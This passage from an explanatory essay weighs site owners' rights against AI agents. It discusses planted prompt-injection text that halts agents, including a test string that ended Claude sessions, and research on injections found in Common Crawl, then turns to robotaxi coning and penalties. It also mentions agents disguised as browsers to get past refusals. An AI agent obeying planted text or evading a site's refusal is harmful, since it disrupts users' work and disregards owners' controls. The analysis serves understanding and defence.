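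An owner's objection needs a legal basis, such as a contract, copyright or the law against hacking. Two rulings by one US appeals court show how much can depend on whether a page is public, although neither concerned an AI agent. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court held that a company had broken the federal anti-hacking law by continuing to enter Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had given permission. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the court found that the same law probably didn't apply to collecting profiles that anyone could see without logging in, but a lower court later ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. So an operator shouldn't assume that a user's permission overrides an owner's clear objection, especially behind a login.

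An owner who is entitled to refuse an agent still shouldn't disrupt its work elsewhere. If a server rejects the agent's request, the agent loses access to one page and can continue elsewhere. The test string that Kingsbury used ended the whole conversation, including any work unrelated to the blog. It also affected readers who had never sent spam and only wanted Claude to summarise a post.

The question is harder when other people work with the owner's material. When a commenter asked Kingsbury whether the string would also keep Claude from working with the commenter's code, Kingsbury thought it would and was inclined to try it. But programmers often copy one another's projects, so the string could stop someone legitimately working on a copy. A project that doesn't want AI-written contributions can put that in its rules and reject them when they arrive.

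Planted text is also an unreliable barrier. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that it currently hinders and disrupts agents more than it controls them. Owners will usually do better to refuse known agents at the server, limit how many pages a visitor can request, or require a login. These measures won't stop an agent disguised as an ordinary browser, but an operator who uses a disguise to get past a refusal has little ground to object to the owner's next countermeasure.

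A responsible operator should make its agent identify itself, obey robots.txt and leave when a site refuses it. The user loses access to a page now and then, but site owners have less reason to plant text that could make the whole task fail.

### Text on somebody else's page

A person who plants text on someone else's site can't claim the owner's right to refuse visitors. The owner may welcome agents and never learn that a comment is turning them away. Site operators placed most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, but 17.6% were in material that other people supply to a platform, such as job postings and marketplace listings. An employer has a reasonable interest in how software reads its own job advertisement, but that interest doesn't extend to ending the session of an agent comparing 50 advertisements for a job seeker.

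The Wikipedia editors who stopped the agent TomWikiAssist were in an unusual position because they enforce the site's rules but don't own it. They had the authority to block the agent's account, but not to end its work elsewhere.

An agent can't tell from the wording alone who wrote a notice banning AI systems, but it can compare the notice with robots.txt and the site's terms, which ordinary commenters can't edit. If a comment announces a ban but the owner's rules allow agents, the agent can ignore the comment and continue, and the agent's operator can report the comment to the site. If the owner's rules also prohibit agents, the agent should leave, whoever wrote the comment. Malware authors who plant text to stop a scanner don't have a site owner's claim to exclude agents.

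### When penalties work and when to change the agent

Penalties work best when the police can identify the offender and the offender has something to lose. The Denver man has been hard to identify, even though there is video of him and the Toyota is linked to a leasing company. The charging decision may have made this harder, because investigators have less reason to demand rental records if prosecutors don't believe there was a crime.

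Suppose one coning in 30 leads to a $300 fine. The expected penalty is then $10 per coning, which would hardly deter anyone who feels strongly about robotaxis. A fine ten times as large would raise it to only $100. If the police identified a man who would have coned 30 cars after his third, and he then stopped, they would prevent the other 27 attacks. Operators would therefore gain more from faster identification than from heavier fines. But Safe Street Rebel's complaints included surveillance, and each video a company gives to the police strengthens that complaint.

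The effect of a penalty also depends on the person's motive. A driver who depends on a ride service might care more about losing access to it than about a small fine. Activists who want publicity might welcome a trial. On the web, a person can plant text anonymously from another country, and the author of a malicious package already risks prosecution for theft. Penalties would add little in such cases, so operators have to rely on agents that recover well from tampering.

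Faster recovery also helps with accidental stops. Suppose a fleet has 30 deliberate stops and 300 accidental ones in a season, and each costs the operator and the public $500 in total. Preventing every deliberate stop would save $15,000, while halving the cost of every stop through faster recovery would save $82,500. Leaving aside the cost of each approach, halving the cost of every stop saves more whenever accidental stops outnumber deliberate ones, as they probably do in most cities.

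Better design won't help when someone stands in front of a robotaxi or parks a car across its path, so the operator has to persuade the person to leave or ask the police to intervene. Penalties are most useful against this kind of blocking and against people who keep coming back after the operator has dealt with any reasonable complaint.

Santa Monica shows why the operator should look at the complaint first. When the trial court restricted the charging lots in July 2026, it found that the city would probably win its nuisance claim and that the harm to residents outweighed the harm to Waymo. The court also noted that Waymo could still offer rides all night with cars charged during the day, according to City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026). The appeal court suspended the order before hearing the city's response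 and didn't decide whether the trial court was right, according to a later city statement. Waymo could still win, but charging fewer cars there at night would remove the residents' main reason for blocking them, which a restraining order against one neighbour would not do.

Operators can look for such problems, like the one on the dead-end street in San Francisco, before anyone puts out a cone. They should record complaints together with stops at the same location. Otherwise, an engineer who sees only that a car got stuck behind a cone may try to make the planner less cautious, even though the car had no good reason to be on that street.
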